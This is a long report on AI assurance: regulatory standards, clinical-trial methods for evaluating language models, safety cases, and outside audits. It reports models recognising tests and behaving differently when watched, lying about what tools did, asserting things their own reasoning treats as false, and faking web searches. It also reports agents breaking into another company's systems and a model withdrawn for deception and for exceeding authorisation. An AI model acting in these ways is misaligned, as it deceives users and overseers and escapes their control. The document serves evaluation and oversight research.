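EASA is also turning its guidance into rules, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not answered them by September, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on more advanced automation, in which the person in charge may be elsewhere or absent, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

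### Rules for cars

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, supplements two older car safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers systems that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that sun glare can blind. Neural networks often fail in the second way, because a network can run exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian.

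Developers still derive safety requirements from the hazards to the vehicle, design protection around the AI, and test it. They must also consider whether their data are accurate and complete, and collect evidence for an argument that the whole system is safe enough. The document sets no maximum level like the one in the aviation draft. It also gives no detailed guidance on specific methods such as deep neural networks, so two manufacturers could follow it and collect very different amounts of evidence.

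ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026. Until ISO revises it, an assessor who reads that a car's AI complies with it should ask which operating conditions the developer listed, how many test examples came from each, and how often the network failed in the worst of them.

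## Applying clinical trial procedure to general-purpose AI models

Tests and proofs need a specification. Nobody has written a complete one for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, because their developers do not know everything people will use them for. Clinical trials look like a promising alternative because investigators can find out whether a drug works without knowing why.

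### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London responded to critics of medical AI who had objected that doctors should not follow a program whose reasoning nobody can inspect. He argued that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Trusting a plausible explanation over a test has also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made a recurrence less likely, until trials showed the theory was false. London concluded that accuracy matters most, and that insisting on simpler but less accurate programs could lead to deaths.

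Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend the preference for interpretable programs against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice". They have a point, because an accurate prediction helps a patient only if the doctor knows what to do with it.

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, develop London's suggestion into a scheme. Drug trials produce more than a verdict on a molecule. By the end of them, a company also knows which patients, doses and outcomes the drug works for, and roughly where it stops working. Ratti and Zuchowski want AI developers to collect similar information in three areas:

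- the boundaries of reliable use, such as who can operate the system and what data it learned from
- performance, including results for different groups of people and the reasons for choosing each measurement
- function, meaning what the output is for and whether it can serve that purpose.

A neural network trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had given them intensive care. The prediction was accurate for patients treated that way, but a hospital that used it to decide who should get intensive care could have sent home patients who needed it.

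Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish two senses of reliability. A system has "ensemble-reliability" if it consistently gives adequate outputs in the setting where its developers built and tested it. It has "use-reliability" if it also does so in a new setting, which users can expect only if the new conditions fall within the documented boundaries. Suppose the infusion pump's developer trains an assistant at a hospital whose solution holds 5 milligrams of the drug per millilitre. The assistant learns to recommend 2 millilitres an hour, which delivers 10 milligrams. It has ensemble-reliability, but it lacks use-reliability at a hospital that buys a solution twice as strong, where 2 millilitres an hour delivers 20 milligrams, double the pharmacist's limit.

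Their examples are systems that classify or predict something specific, such as disease in an X-ray, so developers can describe each system's boundaries and function fairly precisely. A general-purpose model has so many possible users and uses that developers could not give specific answers to much of the form.

### Where the comparison with a drug breaks down

Medical investigators can describe the population of patients they want to study and enrol a sample, but nobody has a list of all the prompts (questions and instructions) that people will send to a model. Evaluators often write test prompts themselves or choose ones that have caused trouble before, so the failure rate applies to those prompts and not to ordinary use. A company can instead sample its users' real conversations, but those were with the previous model, and people may use the new one differently.

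A drug also has an indication, the condition it is approved to treat, and a dose. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but they can see from the label that this goes beyond the approved use. A general-purpose model has no such label. The nearest thing it has to a dose may be how long it works without supervision. AI agents, models that take actions such as running programs, can take hundreds of steps on one task. Suppose a test of single steps shows that an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of them. If its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one in about 39% of tasks that take 500 steps.

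The AI model, which corresponds to the treatment in a clinical trial, does not stay fixed either. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that OpenAI had at least four versions of GPT-5 in use at different times between August 2025 and March 2026.

Most evaluations measure a surrogate endpoint, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, rather than whether anyone comes to harm. A model might refuse a direct request but answer it when a user splits it into five innocent-looking questions. Trials of people using AI come closer to measuring harm, but no ethics committee would let participants carry out an attack to see whether it succeeded.

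Evaluators have one advantage over medical investigators because they can send the same prompt to two models and compare the answers. But they have to choose the right comparison, since a new model may be safer than the previous one and still give a would-be attacker more help than an internet search does.

Test prompts are often not independent, because evaluators may write one scenario and produce many variants by changing names or wording. Users also copy each other after release. Once somebody finds wording that gets past a model's safeguards, thousands of people may use it the next day. Drug trials have no real equivalent, because patients do not search for ways to make a drug dangerous and then share them.

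### No harmful answer in 1,000 prompts

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 independent prompts and gets no harmful answers. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the model's answers could still be harmful. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that is up to 30,000 harmful answers a day. The true number may be far lower, but 1,000 prompts are too few to show that.

The result is weaker if the 1,000 prompts are really 100 scenarios with ten variants each. If the answers to variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for patients on the same ward gives

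1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The test then provides about as much information as 182 independent prompts. The upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 165,000 harmful answers a day.

To bring the limit down to one harmful answer a day, the evaluator would need to run 30 million independent prompts without a failure. People could not read that many answers, so another model would have to grade them. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, people would have to review 30,000 false alarms. All these limits assume that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send.

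### A test subject that recognises the test

In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars had the software. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on roads.

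Language models can recognise tests and may behave better during them, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the rule for detecting tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. But a language model can learn such a rule during training without anyone intending it, and nobody can reliably find it by reading the model's weights. Blinding does not solve this problem, because the model takes the place of the treatment in a clinical trial, and it may behave differently when tested.

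Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. Across six groups of standard tests, the copy labelled between 98.89% and 100% of each group's records as evaluations, with an unweighted average of 99.72%. The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

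A copy of a model that is asked directly whether it is being tested may recognise tests more often than the model does while it is working. In 26.8% of tests for scheming, which look for models that pursue hidden aims, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. The share was 1.2% in tests for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. These figures could understate how often the model recognises tests, because it may do so without writing it down. Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 is several versions old, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

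### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method that is closer to measuring cars on the road. It works in four steps:

1. Take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer.
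3. Have another model grade the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
4. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The copy of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the simulated exchanges as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The rate dropped from nearly 100% because the simulated conversations consist mostly of real users' messages and so contain few signs of a test, not because the model had become worse at spotting tests. Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for evaluations seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

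Williams and colleagues used the method to predict 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The table shows five of them, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
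| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across several releases, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, the last in the table, was that the behaviour would become rarer. Its rate instead more than tripled, and the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which they think they can reduce.

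When a rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct in 7 of 13.

The data did not support the main preregistered hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates of misbehaviour better than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. A second preregistered comparison, with OpenAI's usual test, favoured the simulation (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmation.

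OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered. The paper adds that the researchers registered predictions before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. With the original predictions, neither comparison was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The simulation also cannot detect rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen about 50 times a day in a system that handles 10 million messages a day. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. The ChatGPT study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and simulated only one answer at a time.

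Simulating agents is harder, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools, using records of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. When the second model had enough information about the original tasks, a third model could hardly tell the simulated records from real ones.

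Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so an outsider could check a developer's figures only roughly.

### Trial habits that evaluators have adopted

The OpenAI study followed several clinical trial practices. The researchers publicly preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, gave measures of uncertainty, and reported that their main hypothesis had failed.

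Other evaluators have adopted some of these practices. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, recommends that evaluators report standard errors, adjust them for groups of related questions, and compare models question by question. Several large developers publish safety frameworks that state in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, although a developer can rewrite its own framework. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological dangers, serves some of the same purposes as CONSORT does for clinical trials. Developers who follow it explain what a test measured, how they ran it, and how to interpret the results.

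Staged release of an AI model resembles the phases of drug development. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. But an AI developer can widen access whenever it thinks the model is ready, while a drug company needs the regulator's approval before general sale.

Evaluators have been slower to adopt the practices that limit a developer's control over its own evidence. No US law requires a company to register an evaluation before running it or to publish a disappointing result. Readers therefore cannot tell how many tests a company ran but did not report, which was the problem with the antidepressant trials. Few evaluations name one primary outcome that would stop a release. The developer also usually decides when testing is finished, without an independent monitoring committee.

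### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

In the US, some people want the government to approve AI models before release, as the FDA does with drugs. In May 2026 the Trump administration was preparing an executive order on AI, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, publicly compared its plan with the FDA. The leaked draft described in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) did not fit that comparison, because companies would have chosen whether to give the government access to their most powerful models for 90 days before release. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would have done classified tests. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he thought the order might slow American companies down.

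Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the review period to 30 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Any such requirement would have to come from Congress.

The government nevertheless restricted two releases within weeks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a limited release for two weeks. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staff member, describes this as licensing in practice and complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had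 to do to get permission. In August, De Mooy reported that the White House planned to keep its review framework secret.

About a month after the Anthropic shutdown, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the AI industry. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that he based the idea on FINRA, a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government oversight. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before entering the US market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had instead argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

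On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. In October, *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wanted an approval system like the FDA's. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a system closer to aviation's assurance levels than to drug approval. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards at each level, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

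### The case for approval before release

Supporters of approval argue that companies should not judge their own products. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that drug companies must run trials under the FDA's rules, whereas AI companies test their models privately and outsiders often lack the data and computing power to check the results. She also argues that a review is meaningful oversight only if poor results have consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

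The second argument is about irreversible harm. After an explosion at a chemical plant, courts can make the owner compensate the victims. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that no such payment is possible after a catastrophe, so the government must be able to test a model and stop its release beforehand. This argument is especially strong for models that anyone can download, because a company can't recall those copies the way it can switch off a model on its own computers.

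### The case against

Opponents doubt that a regulator would know what to test, since a general-purpose model has no stated use. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. He would rather apply existing laws to the use of AI in each industry.

De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable but wants the government to publish the abilities that trigger it, the deadlines and the outcomes. The tests could stay classified. US export rules worked this way for decades, with published limits on things like encryption key length.

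Approval would also take time and money. A thirty-day review, though short for a drug, is long for a model that its developer may replace within months, and every new version could need another review. During a review, people could not use the new model for beneficial work, such as finding security flaws before attackers do. OpenAI has called for mandatory government testing, but The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such testing would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the US market.

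The government may not have enough experts either. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, argues that it should accredit private organisations to check models rather than try to check every one itself.

These objections are strongest against a requirement to show that a model is safe in general. A regulator could more easily require tests for a few specific dangers, such as a model helping novices do laboratory work with viruses. Investigators can choose an endpoint, a comparison group and a pass mark for such a test. The regulator would have to publish the pass mark but keep the test questions secret, because a developer that had the questions could train its model to pass.

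## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A hospital that wants to buy the infusion pump may receive a coverage report, a proof, a review record, a log of operating hours and a trial result. Each supports a narrow claim about the pump, but the hospital needs to know whether the pump is safe enough for its patients. Engineers use a safety case to argue from the separate pieces of evidence to an overall conclusion about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Since 2014 the FDA has recommended that makers of infusion pumps submit one.

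### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim about a system in a particular setting. The developer breaks this into sub-claims until each is small enough for a test, proof or study to support. The argument explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together support the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe a strict version that they call Assurance 2.0. It allows five kinds of step, which the pump can illustrate:

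- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The pump stops reliably" becomes "the pump misses fewer than one required stop per million hours".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as one about the code and another about the motor.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with another that implies it. A claim about the source code can stand in for one about the machine code if the compiler is correct.
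- **Calculation** derives a figure, such as the upper limit on the failure rate after 3 million hours without a failure.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a result to the claim it supports.

Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Anyone can attach a doubt, or "defeater", to any part of the case. Before finishing the case, the developer must refute each doubt or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The doubts and answers stay on file, so a later assessor can see whether somebody has already dealt with a concern.

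Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a developer measured from what the developer wants to conclude. "The tests achieved full MC/DC and found no errors" is a measurement. In their example, the useful conclusion is only that the program has no unreachable code. As the exclusive-or fault shows, a developer needs a further reason to conclude that the stop rule is correct.

### A safety case for the pump

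Suppose the developer claims that the pump and its alarm protect patients from overdoses on this hospital's general wards. A proof attempt exposed the exclusive-or fault, and the developer corrected it. The other three planted faults remain, and the trial result is the same as in the earlier example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement states the right dose limit | Four engineers reviewed and approved it | No pharmacist read it, and the limit is in the wrong unit |
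| The code follows the requirement | Full MC/DC with every test passed, and a machine-checked proof | The proof treats saving a rate as a single step, so it misses the timing fault |
| The pump misses fewer than one stop per million hours | 3 million hours without a reported failure | Those hours came from the version before the correction |
| The alarm prevents harm | A trial with 5,400 patients | Dosing errors harmed 267 patients with the alarm and 270 without it |

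The trial does not support the last sub-claim. A developer could hide this by writing that the trial "found no increase in harm", which is roughly true but is little evidence that the alarm prevents harm. An honest developer would withdraw the sub-claim and narrow the top claim to what the pump does without the alarm.

The other evidence looks stronger than it is because so much of it depends on one document. The tests, the proof and the operating log all use the written requirement to decide what counts as correct. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the dose limit in it is right. All three kinds of evidence would look the same if the limit were wrong, so they leave her at 90%. But if a pharmacist who would notice a wrong limit 95% of the time reads the requirement and finds no mistake, the assessor's confidence rises to

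0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4%

An hour of the pharmacist's time would do more to address this doubt than 3 million hours of operation. She would probably find the mistake on this pump.

The argument also assumes that the four sub-claims cover every way the pump could cause an overdose, but they miss at least one. If a nurse takes the tube out of the pump without closing the clamp, gravity can empty the bag into the patient even if all four sub-claims are true. Only a good hazard analysis can expose a gap like this, because the case contains no evidence about it for an assessor to question.

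### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct.

BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. The ministry's team later classified the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work.

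The safety case had the parts a good one needs, including a list of hazards and an independent adviser. But the people who wrote it were looking for support for a conclusion they already held. A long operating record encouraged them, as the uneventful treatments in Tyler had encouraged users of the Therac-25.

### Looking for reasons to doubt a safety case

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that view. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in building a safety case, but they think a safety case can counter them. A developer can start from the claim that the pump is unsafe and try to refute each reason for believing it.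 Someone else can write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

Independent challenge helps only if the challenger examines the evidence and can withhold approval. The Nimrod's adviser was formally independent but did not provide this kind of challenge. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the name would not imply that the equipment was safe.

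Developers should also state how confident they are, separately from how safe they think the system is. For example, they might claim that the system has fewer than one missed stop per million hours, and add that the evidence makes them 95% sure of this. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of four sub-claims, in the worst case her doubts add up and she can be only 80% sure that all four are true. To be 95% sure of all four even in that case, she would need to be about 98.75% sure of each.

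Numerical estimates of confidence in a safety argument can seem more precise than they are. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for calculating these estimates and showed that the methods could produce implausible results. The estimates are more useful for finding the weakest part of a safety case than for deciding whether to approve the product.

### Whether safety cases improve decisions

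There is little evidence that safety cases have the benefits claimed for them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a 2017 NASA report. The report sets out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. A survey like this can collect experience and opinion, but it cannot show how the same assessors would have decided without a safety case.

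Accident records also do not show whether safety cases make systems safer. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Equipment, management and other rules changed too, so a fall in accidents would not show which change had caused it. Civil aviation has an excellent record with software, but its software standard, DO-178C, does not require an explicit safety case.

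Researchers could test the method directly by randomly assigning assessors to receive the pump's evidence either as separate documents or in a safety case, then counting how many in each group approved the faulty pump. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with real regulators. For now, the main argument for safety cases is that they make the reasoning visible, so other people can find mistakes in it.

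### Where AI assurance might go wrong

In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, AI assurance can fail because it addresses the wrong risks, because its methods are too weak for the risks it does address, or because its claims are not explained to the public.

They criticise the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for focusing on catastrophes caused by malicious users. They add that minor risks can also become intolerable when a system repeats them on a large scale.

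Bloomfield and Rushby start their criticism of the methods from how engineers build aircraft. Engineers describe the environment and what the system must do, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. They specify, build and verify the system only after these steps. Bloomfield and Rushby state that failures of verification have caused no accidents in modern aircraft. They attribute the accidents to the earlier steps, and give the 737 MAX as a typical example.

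A developer who doesn't know where people will use a general-purpose model can hardly do those earlier steps, and the later ones are difficult for any trained network. That leaves testing the model from outside, including red-teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods provide "very low confidence". Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for guaranteed safe AI is more ambitious, but Bloomfield and Rushby think it covers only three of their eight steps, leaving out the hazard analysis and the check on the safety requirements.

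One recommendation is to work through a few representative applications in full. For an AI assistant that recommends infusion rates, for example, the pump's developer can analyse the hazards on a ward, and the model's supplier can work out which facts about the model would help the developer. If a separate program blocked any rate above a set limit, less of the safety case would depend on the model.

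Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York take a similar view in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the argument about the model to arguments about the whole system and the people it affects. A grounded one follows established safety practice, in which the setting matters and greater risks require more evidence. For the pump's assistant, the developer would have to argue that the model gives accurate advice, that the pump remains safe when the advice is wrong, and that the patients who bear the risk also benefit.

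The York approach would expose problems that no test of the model could find, such as nurses no longer checking its advice. It suits a hospital product better than a model still in training, which has no ward, users or patients to describe. A case this broad can also become very long, and Haddon-Cave's experience suggests that few people will read it carefully.

### What OpenAI requires before training and release

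*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies building the most advanced models should be able to explain why each one is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI moved towards this after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train any of their most advanced models by reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

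The team responsible for a training run would have to show, among other things, that it had reviewed the training data, tested the model's behaviour and tracked whether the model recognised tests. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The team must answer the dissent. The senior reviewers are a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan to pause every run that depends on the safety case if somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate it.

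The dissent is a sensible remedy for confirmation bias, as long as employees feel free to write a harsh one. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* warns that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's reply that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

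In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of thezvi's worries is that developers list the risks they can think of and treat the list as complete, which was also a weakness of the pump's safety case.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the idea to the rest of a model's life. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" look at these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations.

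In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised.

The evidence behind such decisions is still indirect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources: fixed tests for known kinds of misbehaviour, records of what models do in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The company acknowledges it cannot test a model in every situation. It also found that models which often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if they behaved well only when tested. Models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the tests help to compare models even if they do not give an accurate failure rate.

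### The outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and thezvi describes the terms of those agreements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
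| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

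ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, saved copies of models and discussions with staff, depending on the assessment. That is far more than outsiders normally see. But none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Critics say that this is not employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Apollo may speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

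OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential Apollo's right to explain publicly how its work was limited. Apollo soon used this right. In December, its head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

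A narrow assessment can find a serious problem, but it cannot support a broad claim of safety, because an assessor who sees only part of one model's training cannot know what happened in the rest.

### Access and the power to refuse

The assessors' position differs from a regulator's in who decides what they see, and in what happens if they are not satisfied.

| | OpenAI's assessors | FAA, for a new airliner | FDA, for a new drug |
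|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI and the assessor, by agreement | Law and regulation | Law and regulation |
| What they can examine | Selected models, records and staff | The design data, with any inspections and tests the FAA needs | Data on each patient, with inspections of hospitals and the company |
| What they can refuse | Nothing; they can criticise in public | The certificate the aircraft needs | Permission to sell the drug |

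Regulators have weaknesses too. The FAA relies on aircraft makers' own employees for some approvals, and the FDA keeps trade secrets out of the reviews it publishes. But a company that withholds evidence from either agency risks losing permission to sell its product. If OpenAI withholds evidence from Apollo, Apollo can say so but can't stop OpenAI from releasing the model.

Illinois will require outside audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. Their value will depend on whether auditors can demand the underlying evidence, including dissents and failed tests, or can only read the finished safety case. The Nimrod's safety case looked complete to people who did not examine the open hazards.

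An audit only assesses the evidence, so somebody must also be able to stop a release if the auditor finds that evidence inadequate. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove they have sufficient safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this requirement and what part governments might play.
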